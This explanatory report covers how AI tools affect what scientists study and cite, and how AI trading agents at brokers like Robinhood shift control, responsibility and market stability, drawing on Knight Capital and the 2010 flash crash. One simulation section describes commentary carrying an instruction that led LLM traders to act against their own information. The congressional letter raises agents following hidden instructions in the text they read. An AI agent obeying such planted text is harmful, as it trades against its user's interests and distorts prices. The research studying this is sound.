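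So far, there is little sign that shared AI tools are narrowing what whole fields study. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues compared the wording and technical terms of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). If scientists were converging on fewer topics, papers should have become more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but in physics and mathematics they didn't. In computer science, papers had been growing more alike since 2015, and the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Researchers there were already converging on subjects such as deep learning. This fits Popular AI's summary of a study of 7.2 million papers (2026), in which AI breakthroughs drew attention towards the successful approaches.

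Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of the apparent large rise in similarity among health and life sciences papers after 2022 to standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' roles. When they removed 105 common phrases of this kind, the trend came closer to the steady ones in physics and mathematics.

This is useful evidence against a large change, but there could still have been a small one. Two papers picked at random from a field hardly overlap, so the average may barely change when some scientists start studying similar topics. Many papers published in 2025 also report projects that began before their authors had capable AI tools. And because the measure is based on what papers are about, it could stay the same even if a field cited fewer sources.

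### Evidence that language models broaden reading

The best evidence on citations suggests that AI search does not narrow what researchers cite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 as a natural experiment, because Bing had added a language model to its search engine and Google had not yet done so on that scale. Using records of 246 million views and downloads, the researchers compared readers who reached the preprint archive arXiv through Bing with those who reached it through Google, before and after the launch.

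Relative to Google's users, Bing's users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate after the launch. They also opened documents that were about 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find relevant passages inside long texts, which would explain the increase in book use.

They then checked whether scientists also cited different work. They looked for statistical signs of AI writing in preprint abstracts and treated the first abstract with such signs as the moment a scientist adopted a language model. Compared with similar scientists whose abstracts showed no such signs, adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this change was not statistically significant in SSRN, the social science archive. The works adopters cited were also about four and a half months (0.379 years) newer and had 2.34% less citation impact.

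These differences are small, but they are evidence against the fear that language models send everyone to the most famous papers. They are weaker evidence about AI search, because the method detects AI writing, so a scientist who searches with a chatbot but writes without one would count as a non-user. Scientists also chose when to adopt AI and may have changed their reading for other reasons at the same time. The data end in June 2024, before tools such as ChatGPT Deep Research came into wide use.

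The study also measures what kind of work scientists cite, not whether they all cite the same work. Suppose three scientists used to cite three different famous papers, and an AI tool now leads them all to the same recent, little-known one. Their references are now newer and less cited, so by these measures their reading has broadened. But the group now cites one paper instead of three. Kusumegi and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of Alemohammad and colleagues, whose models had no information about how famous papers were and still favoured the same ones.

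### AlphaFold and the less-studied proteins

AI can also change what scientists study by giving them new information. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the release of AlphaFold's predicted structures as a natural experiment with 546,646 proteins. Experimenters had already solved the structures of a small minority, so the predictions added little for those. AlphaFold provided the first structures for the rest. If structures influence what scientists choose to study, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021.

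From 2017 to 2020, research on proteins with solved structures and research on those with unsolved structures grew at similar rates. After AlphaFold's release, the number of papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, and by 2024 the relative increase had reached 35% to 40%. These papers were about topics such as a protein's function or its role in disease, not the structures themselves. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that an unrelated event caused the shift.

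Hill and Stein describe AlphaFold as a "floodlight" that widened the set of proteins scientists study. Before its release, proteins with solved structures each had on average nine to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, and they still get far more attention. Hill and Stein did not find a similar shift in early drug research, although their estimates there are imprecise. Drug developers may first need to learn what a protein does, and knowing its shape isn't enough to determine that.

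*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change among scientists who solve protein structures by experiment. In the 245,396 structures examined, the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which its predictions were most reliable.

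### How the findings could all hold

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation for why one AI tool might draw scientists towards familiar topics and another might draw them away. It depends on where the tool improves a scientist's chances most:

information gain = chance of success with the tool ÷ chance of success without it

In an invented example, a scientist can study either a familiar protein or a novel one at the same cost. Success with the novel protein would be worth four times as much but is much less likely.

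| | Familiar protein (worth 1) | Novel protein (worth 4) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% chance, expected value 0.60 | 10% chance, expected value 0.40 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 90% chance, expected value 0.90 | 11% chance, expected value 0.44 | Familiar |
| Tool that helps most where data are scarce | 66% chance, expected value 0.66 | 30% chance, expected value 1.20 | Novel |

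Both tools improve the scientist's chances with both proteins, but the tool for plentiful data helps more with the familiar protein. Sun and colleagues call such tools "data-reinforcing" and the other kind "frontier-expanding". AlphaFold seems to be frontier-expanding because its predictions are often good even for proteins unlike those whose structures experimenters have solved. Many of the methods in the study by Hao and colleagues may be data-reinforcing, since they work best where scientists have already gathered a lot of data.

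The balance between familiar and novel research could shift as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar research easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI makes novel research attractive. There is some evidence that scientists still keep to what AI does well. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports on an Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions, which found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well and not on the problems they called hardest. However, they may still be working on those problems without AI.

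AI search tools could belong to either kind. They may help most with unfamiliar subjects, where a scientist doesn't know the right words to search for, or with subjects whose papers are recent, free and easy for software to read. Even a tool that widens each scientist's reading could make a group's reading more alike if it leads them to the same papers.

Whether shared AI tools harm a field depends partly on how much research the field already has. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a simple model in which AI lets scientists complete more studies but gives those studies the same blind spots. In the model, a field learns most from a mixture of human and AI work, and the best share of AI is lower in mature fields, where another study adds little. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how strong the shared blind spots are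 in practice.

### A study that could separate the explanations

So many scientists now use AI daily that it would be hard to run a trial that withheld AI search from some of them. Researchers could instead give everyone an AI search tool and vary how much the results overlap. In one group of laboratories, the tool would rank papers the same way for everyone. In another, it would choose at random among papers of similar relevance, so two people who asked the same question would see partly different results. Both groups would have equally capable AI, so a difference between them would come from the shared ranking.

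The researchers would need to record which papers each scientist saw, opened and later cited. They could then measure how much any two scientists in the same group overlapped in their reading, and count the relevant papers that nobody in the group had opened. Averages such as the age or fame of the references would not be enough. They would also need to follow the laboratories for several years, because a change in reading may take that long to affect which projects people start.

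To separate the effects of search from those of research methods, the trial could also offer half the laboratories in each group extra help with using AI to analyse data. If AI analysis's need for data causes the narrowing, laboratories with this help should move towards data-rich topics whichever search tool they have. If shared rankings cause it, reading should overlap more in the group with identical rankings, even among scientists who never use AI for analysis.

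Companies already hold some of the records needed to learn whether scientists who receive the same suggestions go on to study the same things. Liao and colleagues were able to study individual scientists' messages because OpenAI runs the service those scientists used. With the scientists' consent, researchers could answer the question by linking such records to the scientists' later publications.

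## How a trade passes from a person to an AI agent

In trading, an AI agent can find the information, make the decision and act on it, sometimes while its user is asleep, whereas a scientist who reads papers chosen by an AI tool still has to decide what to do about them. How much control the trader gives up depends on which parts of the trade the agent handles.

### The steps of a trade

Suppose an investor wants to put money into companies that will gain from rising demand for electricity. If she does everything herself, her trade has eight steps:

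1. Goal: she decides what she wants and how much she could bear to lose.
2. Information: she reads about companies that might benefit.
3. Decision: she chooses to buy shares in a company that makes transformers.
4. Size: she decides to spend $1,000.
5. Order: she tells her broker to buy, either at the current price or only below a price she names.
6. Risk check: the broker's software confirms that she has the money and that the order isn't wildly out of line.
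7. Execution: the broker sends the order out and gets the shares.
8. Review: she looks later at whether the purchase did what she wanted.

Professional investors have long used software for the later steps. A pension fund that asked for a million shares at once would push up the price, so an execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, gives the example of an algorithm that aims for the day's average price, weighted by volume:

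average price = total value of the shares traded ÷ number of shares traded

In FMSB's example, AI models forecast prices and volumes but don't choose what the fund buys. Ordinary code then splits and times the orders.

An automated strategy with fixed rules covers more of the steps. The investor might write a rule to buy $100 worth of a company's shares whenever the price falls by 2% in a day. She decides once, in advance, and the software places the order each time the condition is met.

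A language-model agent can start from a customer's goal, without being told which companies to buy. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the American stockbroker, includes a sample instruction to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry.

| Step | Execution algorithm | Fixed rules | Agent with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
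| Goal | Person | Person | Person |
| Information | Person | Person chooses the data in advance | Agent |
| Decision to buy or sell | Person | Person, through the rule | Agent |
| Size | Person sets the total | Person, through the rule | Agent, within any limits |
| Order | Algorithm | Software | Agent |
| Risk check | Software | Software | Software, plus the person if they approve each trade |
| Execution | Software | Software | Software |
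| Review | Person | Person | Person, if they look |

The same agent can also follow a fixed rule, so the instruction matters more than the technology. Similarly, Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that generations of financial automation differ mainly in how much of the work they take over, and less in how sophisticated their models are.

Fixed rules and agents also fail in different ways. The investor can predict what her rule will do and test it on past prices, but it will keep buying shares in a company heading for bankruptcy. An agent might read about the bankruptcy and stop. However, she can't predict from her instruction what the agent will buy. If she approves each trade, she regains the decision but bases it on information the agent selected. Sal was in that position when he weighed an investment using a figure his chatbot had invented.

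### How Knight Capital lost control of its orders

Handing over execution can cause large losses even when a person has already decided what to buy. In 2012 a fault in this step cost Knight Capital over $460 million. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and its software was a conventional program, not a language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

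Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, used to count the shares bought so far and stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

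On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and no one acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The router then began to process 212 customer orders through Power Peg. Since nothing was counting the shares any more, it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete.

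In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening. The internal account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

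The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders. It concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, and had fixed only that problem. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

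Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no guidance on when to pull it out of the market. Someone whose AI agent goes wrong could be in the same position, though with far less money at stake. The agent's mistakes might also be harder to spot, because an agent that has misread the news may place only a handful of trades that each look sensible, while Knight's router repeated one absurd action millions of times.

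### What professional firms let AI do

Professional firms appear not to use language models to place orders. FMSB wrote in February 2026 that, as far as it knew, generative AI was not being used in direct trading. Firms most often used AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast prices or to estimate how easily they could sell a share. They also used it for supporting work such as writing research reports. Any AI model's output had to pass through separate controls, such as caps on order size, before it reached the market, and human traders could intervene.

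Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England drew on this review in her June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The review supports this general picture better than the exact claim, because it lists research reports as one example of supporting work but puts more weight on AI that feeds forecasts into trading systems. It also includes trading bots that act on a person's behalf among the uses firms are exploring.

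FMSB based its review on discussions with practitioners at its member firms. They know their own systems well, but they have an interest in persuading regulators that existing controls are enough. A firm that had given a language model more freedom might not have said so. Still, if the review is right, language-model agents that place orders reached individual investors before most large trading firms adopted them.

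### Robinhood's trading agents

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents, such as ones running on Claude or ChatGPT, to a brokerage account. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public had begun rolling out a similar feature in March, and the crypto exchange Coinbase and the lender SoFi followed Robinhood in June.

Connecting an agent took some technical skill. On 29 September, Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which a customer can set up by choosing a name and a model and opening a separate account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in Fortune that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. But in the announcement, Robinhood (2026) wrote that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The 29 million figure therefore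 counts all customers, whether or not they use an agent.

More than 150,000 customers, about one in 190, had already opened agent accounts through the earlier tool, though some may not have traded much in them.

Robinhood also announced that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trades. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include finding a company's ticker symbol, looking up the history of an order and simulating an order, as well as placing or cancelling one. Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's wording doesn't support reading that as 30 million trades. Spread over 150,000 accounts, 30 million uses come to about 200 per account per day, which an agent could reach by checking one price every seven minutes around the clock, without buying anything.

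### Limits, approvals and overnight instructions

Robinhood's agents can trade only with the money in the separate account, and customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. The separate account doesn't always cap the loss, because with some complex options strategies a customer can lose more than they put in. An outside agent that a customer connects can also read the balances, holdings and order history of all their Robinhood accounts.

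Customers can approve each trade before the agent places it. Roberts describes this step as opt-in, but according to Robinhood it is on by default and customers can turn it off.

Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature that turns a single instruction into a standing one. A Loop might check the market every morning and buy when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities all night. At the end of October, *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for the agents, still listed Loops as coming soon.

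Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* sets out the terms on which the company's employees tested an unreleased version. The terms for customers may differ. In the test version, an automated instruction could run as often as once a minute, so one left on from ten at night until six in the morning could check the market 480 times. It could trade after any of those checks if the employee had turned approvals off. Pausing the instruction would prevent new orders but would not cancel those already submitted. The terms also warned employees that they might not see prices or risk disclosures they would see when placing a trade themselves.

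An agent that needs approval for a trade at three in the morning has to wake its user or miss the trade. Anyone who wants an agent to trade while they sleep therefore has a reason to turn approvals off. If they do, only the limits they set beforehand restrain the agent until they wake up.

Suppose the investor puts $2,000 into an agent account, allows trades of up to $200 and goes to bed. The agent finds a two-year-old article about a factory fire, treats it as current news and sells some of her shares in the company that owns the factory. The limit caps that sale at $200, but unless the error is corrected, the agent may sell another $200 of shares at each later check.

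### Whether automated help makes investors better off

People who trade alone often make mistakes. Many individual investors own only a few stocks, so one company doing badly can cost them a large part of their savings. They also tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which researchers call the disposition effect.

Automated advice can help with both problems. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied customers of an Indian brokerage who began using a tool that recommended a mix of stocks. Customers who had held very few stocks came to hold more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Customers who were already well diversified gained less and traded more. Both groups logged in more often after adopting the tool, so it did not make them stop paying attention. The disposition effect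 also became weaker.

The customers chose whether to use the tool, so some of the change may reflect a new interest in investing. The tool was also limited to spreading risk across a portfolio, so its benefits may not carry over to an agent told to look for opportunities overnight.

Easier trading has hurt investors before. In *Online Investors* (2002), Barber and Odean followed 1,607 people who switched from phone to online trading in the 1990s. They had beaten the market by more than two percentage points a year before switching. Afterwards they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than three points a year. Some of that drop was probably regression to the mean, because people who have just done well are more likely to start trading online, but more trading also means higher costs.

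The costs are easy to underestimate when each trade is small. If an agent buys and sells the whole of a $2,000 account ten times in a month, it trades $40,000 of shares. If each trade costs 0.1%, mostly from the gap between buying and selling prices, the investor pays $40, or 2% of her money. At that pace, she would pay nearly a quarter of it in a year, even on a service that charges no commission. An agent could also reduce these costs if she told it to buy a broad fund once a month and otherwise leave the account alone.

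Neither study involved language-model agents. These reached large brokers only in the spring of 2026, so nobody could yet have followed their users through several years of good and bad markets. It is also unclear what investors learn from using them. A person might come to understand investing better by reading an agent's reasoning before approving a trade, but someone who lets it run overnight practices only reading the results.

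### Who answers for an agent's trade

When an agent loses money, the customer who owns the account bears the loss first. Robinhood tells customers in its disclosures that they assume all risk for the orders their agent places, and that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Roberts reports that the company does not regard hosting an agent as giving financial advice. In its view, a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion is much like one who asked the internet or a friend.

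There is some reason to hold customers responsible for an agent's losses. They choose the goal, decide how much money to risk and can insist on approving every trade. Brokers don't normally compensate people for shares they bought on a friend's tip, and a broker that was liable for every bad trade might refuse to let customers use agents at all.

Unlike a friend, an agent can place the order. Comparing the two made more sense in May, when customers brought agents from elsewhere, than it does for an agent inside Robinhood's app, where Robinhood selects the models on offer and builds the tools they use to trade. Its test agreement describes the agent as a "first-party experience" but leaves responsibility for every trade with the user. Employees had to accept full responsibility if the agent's orders amounted to market manipulation, whether or not they had intended it.

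Members of Congress raised the matter before the agents in the app existed. On 23 June, seven Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, acknowledged that AI might help investors make better decisions and then asked 13 questions. Several concern who owes what to the customer:

- Does a broker owe a customer less if the customer uses an outside agent?
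- When would an agent, or the company that developed it, have to register as a broker or an investment adviser?
- Must an agent act in its user's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest?
- What liability do AI developers bear when their agents trade for individual investors?

In their letter, Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on invented information or on instructions hidden in the text they read. They also asked about many agents making the same trades at once, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

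Existing rules settle part of the question. The rule that Knight broke also covers brokers whose customers direct their own trading. A broker with direct access to a market must have controls against orders that are far too large, duplicated or beyond the customer's means, and a disclaimer to the customer doesn't remove that duty. But these controls wouldn't stop a normal-sized order for a share that makes no sense for the buyer. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, goes somewhat further by recommending that brokers track what agents do and work out where a person needs to oversee them, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

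Responsibility is clearer at large trading firms, at least in principle. FMSB holds that the people who write, use and manage a trading system should be accountable for what it does, just as they would be for manual trades. Those people can inspect and change the system. An individual investor has no comparable knowledge of a language model trained by another company, so making her responsible gives her a reason to be careful but little ability to prevent mistakes. Breeden expects that it will often be unrealistic for a person to check every action an agent takes, and suggests that finance may need new arrangements for accountability.

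Good records would settle some disputes. When Robinhood (2026) launched the earlier tool, it told customers that its support staff could review what they had asked an agent to do and what the agent then did. If a customer told her agent to buy $100 of a share after it fell 2% and the agent bought $1,000, the records would show the mistake. They would help less if she had asked it to look for opportunities while she slept, because almost any trade would match that instruction.

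## What happens to a market when many AI agents act alike

If one investor's agent mistakes an old article about a factory fire for news and sells $200 of shares, the price hardly moves. But if 15,000 agents, equal to about a tenth of Robinhood customers with agent accounts, made the same mistake, they would sell $3 million of shares, which could push down a small company's share price. Other agents could then take the falling price as confirmation of the story and sell too. Customers who had each accepted the risk of a small bad trade would have helped cut the company's value by, say, a tenth, without any of them deciding to.

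Mistakes do much less damage when agents make different ones, because agents that wrongly sell can trade with agents that wrongly buy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets turn orders into prices, points out that a market can work well even when its traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, may make the same errors.

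### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Long before investors had language models, markets moved in ways nobody had chosen. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs that afternoon. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 share index, so a fund that owns shares can sell these contracts to protect itself against a fall. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount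 equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to resell the contracts, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

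Many automated traders stopped while their owners worked out what was happening, which left some individual shares with almost no buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In all, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. CME, the company that runs the exchange, replied that the fund's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the algorithm sold more than half of it while prices were rising again. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders behaved much the same during the fall as before it, so a change in their behaviour doesn't explain the fall. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing large sell orders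 and cancelling them before anyone can accept. They argued that this had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in step. The regulators' account supports this only in part, because the programs did different things and reacted to each other. One program sold a fixed share of the trading volume, others kept their holdings small, and others withdrew. The crash is good evidence that programs can move a market in a way that none of their owners intended, but weaker evidence that similarity between the programs was the reason.

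### Why shared errors don't average out

Ross and colleagues also worked out how much similarity should matter. They split each agent's trade into two parts:

trade = sensitivity × (true value − price) + residual

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. An agent with a sensitivity of 1.5 shares per dollar would buy 30 shares because of the $20 gap. If it buys 34, the residual is 4. Buying the 30 shares pushes the price towards the true value. The residual covers everything else that influenced the agent, such as a recent price trend, the tone of the news or a shortage of cash. It does nothing systematic to close the gap, though it isn't necessarily a mistake.

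In this model the price moves with the average trade, so the residuals do harm only if their average is large. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's residual, a measure of how widely it varies around zero. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' residuals, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The sum of N residuals has N variances and N(N − 1) terms for how pairs of agents move together, each equal to ρσ². Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so:

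variance of the average = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) ÷ N²

This simplifies to:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

As more agents join the market, the first term shrinks, but the second stays the same size because it doesn't contain N, the number of agents.

In an experiment with language models, Ross and colleagues estimated the variance σ² at 0.021 and the covariance ρσ² at 0.010, so the correlation ρ was a little under 0.5.

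| Number of agents | Variance of the average, with the estimated correlation | Variance of the average, if residuals were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | about 0.010 | 0.00002 |

If the agents' residuals were independent, averaging across ten agents would remove nine-tenths of the variance. Because the residuals are correlated, it removes just under half, and adding another 990 agents makes little difference. No matter how many of these agents trade, their average is only about as steady as that of two independent agents.

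The last row is calculated rather than measured, because the experiment used only a handful of models. Ross and colleagues drew random groups of two to eight of these models, and the variance followed the formula closely. The researchers say larger populations still need testing.

### Whether a mixture of models would help

A market could include agents from several companies. To model the effect, Ross and colleagues divide the residual further into a part shared by agents that run on the same family of models, a part shared by all agents because they face the same circumstances, and a part unique to each agent. If these account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. Spreading the agents over many families could then lower the floor from half of the variance to about a fifth,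 but no lower.

The circumstances that agents share can be as ordinary as a starting portfolio. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the agents all started with the same one, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

This calculation assumes that models from different companies have unrelated quirks, but the experiment behind the numbers casts doubt on that. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left for all 21 pairs. What was left was more strongly correlated in pairs of models that scored higher on general capability tests, which don't assess trading. Depending on the test, capability and a shared developer together explained 48% or 58%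 of the variation in correlation between pairs.

Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference, but the experiment could easily have missed one. The paper lists no more than two models from any company, so at most three of the 21 pairs could have shared a company. The result is consistent with another finding, that models from different companies largely favoured the same papers when choosing which to cite.

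The link with capability is also less certain than it looks. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. Ross and colleagues removed only the effect of the gap, so two models that responded sensibly to the same analyst's warning would count as correlated. Some of the measured correlation may therefore reflect shared good judgement. They also averaged five answers per model for each scenario, which removes much of the randomness in single answers. Individual agents would be less correlated than these averages, though the floor, ρσ², should be about the same.

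It is unclear why capable models would respond alike, and Ross and colleagues do not settle the question. The models may detect the same features because they learned from overlapping data, or training on people's preferences may push them towards similar answers.

Telling agents to think differently may not make their choices much more varied. *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?*, a test published on an investment research blog, had a language model pick shares while playing investors with many different philosophies. The combined portfolio shared 92% of its holdings with one the model chose without a persona, and 25 personas gave essentially the same result as 100. This is one test on one period of the market, but the result matches what the formula predicts for highly correlated choices.

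### A market that AI traders made better, then worse

Correlated behaviour can be useful if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after about a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after another third. Some traders were language models and the rest bought and sold at random. The researchers varied the proportion of language models and ran each version five times. Within a run, all the language-model traders used the same model.

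For all three models tested, the more language models there were among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When every trader was a language model, the gap left after the price settled was $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it placed smaller orders for a given gap, so it corrected the price less.

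Part of the improvement comes from the simulation's design. Every AI trader received a noisy estimate of the true value, while the random traders ignored value. Investors in a real market have no such estimate, and the people AI agents replace don't trade at random. The simulation does show that these models act on sound information when they have it, and that agreement among them helps in that case.

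Ross and colleagues then gave the agents commentary to read. In one version, eight generic remarks per round pointed in different directions, and every order the agents placed still moved the price the right way. In the other, all eight remarks said that the estimate overstated the share's value by 25% to 30% and that the agents should trade on a lower figure.

This reversed the agents' effect on the market. When the true value rose to $120 and the price was still near $100, an agent with only the estimate would buy, but one that believed the commentary would calculate that the share was worth about $92 to $96 and sell. Only 68% of Gemini's orders and 54% of Haiku's now went in the right direction. Sonnet's figure was 42%, which is worse than chance. In a market full of such agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Each additional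 agent made the price less accurate because it made the same error as the rest.

The result depends on extreme conditions. The remarks were unanimous, continued in every round, and included an instruction. Real news is seldom like this, except perhaps when someone is deliberately spreading a false story. The researchers ran each version only three times. Every AI trader in a given market used the same model and read the same remarks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared information. Giving each trader different remarks, or mixing the models, would have shown how much each contributed. The simulated market also had only one share, whose value the traders couldn't change.

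The simulation still illustrates a problem that no firm can solve by itself. A firm that chooses the most capable model available probably makes better trades. If capable models do behave more alike, the market could become more fragile when every firm makes that choice, but a firm that switched to a weaker model to add variety would bear the cost alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US central bank, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its models, monitoring can't remove the risk that comes from a shared AI model, so authorities would have to limit dependence on any one AI model in advance. The numbers are illustrative, and the economists describe fitting the theory to real data as the main open problem.

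### Agents that ignore the crowd can still be wrong together

Traders herd when they set aside their own information to follow what others are doing. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that language models herded less than finance professionals whom earlier researchers had tested on the same trading task. Each trader receives a private signal about an asset's value and can see how others have traded. The models followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders would act the same way whatever their own signal was, occurred 0% to 9% of the time with the models and about 20% of the time with the professionals.

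Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence on bubbles. They placed language models in a type of experimental market where human traders regularly push prices far above an asset's known value before a crash. The models generally kept the price near that value, and their bubbles were weaker than people's. So a market with more AI traders might suffer less from fashion and panic. But Hansen and Lee found that explicitly guiding language models to maximise profit could lead them to herd when following the crowd made sense.

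These findings don't conflict with those of Ross and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. In the herding task, traders receive separate signals. If 100 agents each have their own signal, and each signal is right 70% of the time, about 70 of them will trade in the right direction and the majority will almost never be wrong. If all 100 instead read the same news story, and such stories are right 70% of the time, each agent is as accurate as before, but all 100 are wrong at once 30% of the time. No agent copies another in either case, so a test for herding would find none.

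An agent that gives more weight to its own reading of the news than to other traders' behaviour is safe only if other agents read different news or interpret it differently. Human traders who distrust a story may also hesitate when they see others trading against it. A model that ignores other traders avoids copying them, but it also misses that warning.

Herding and shared errors can also reinforce each other. When agents make the same mistake, they move the price, and agents that watch the price then follow it. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, agents that defer more to each other under stress start to move together even without a common shock.

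Language models do not always behave alike. In May 2026 the European Central Bank described simulations in which AI programs played investors who could withdraw their money, as depositors do in a bank run. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs. Language models were less prone to them, but varied so much that their behaviour was hard to predict. How similarly agents behave seems to depend on the task as well as the models, so a correlation measured in one set of trading scenarios may not hold in a crisis.

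### How trading programs can collude without an agreement

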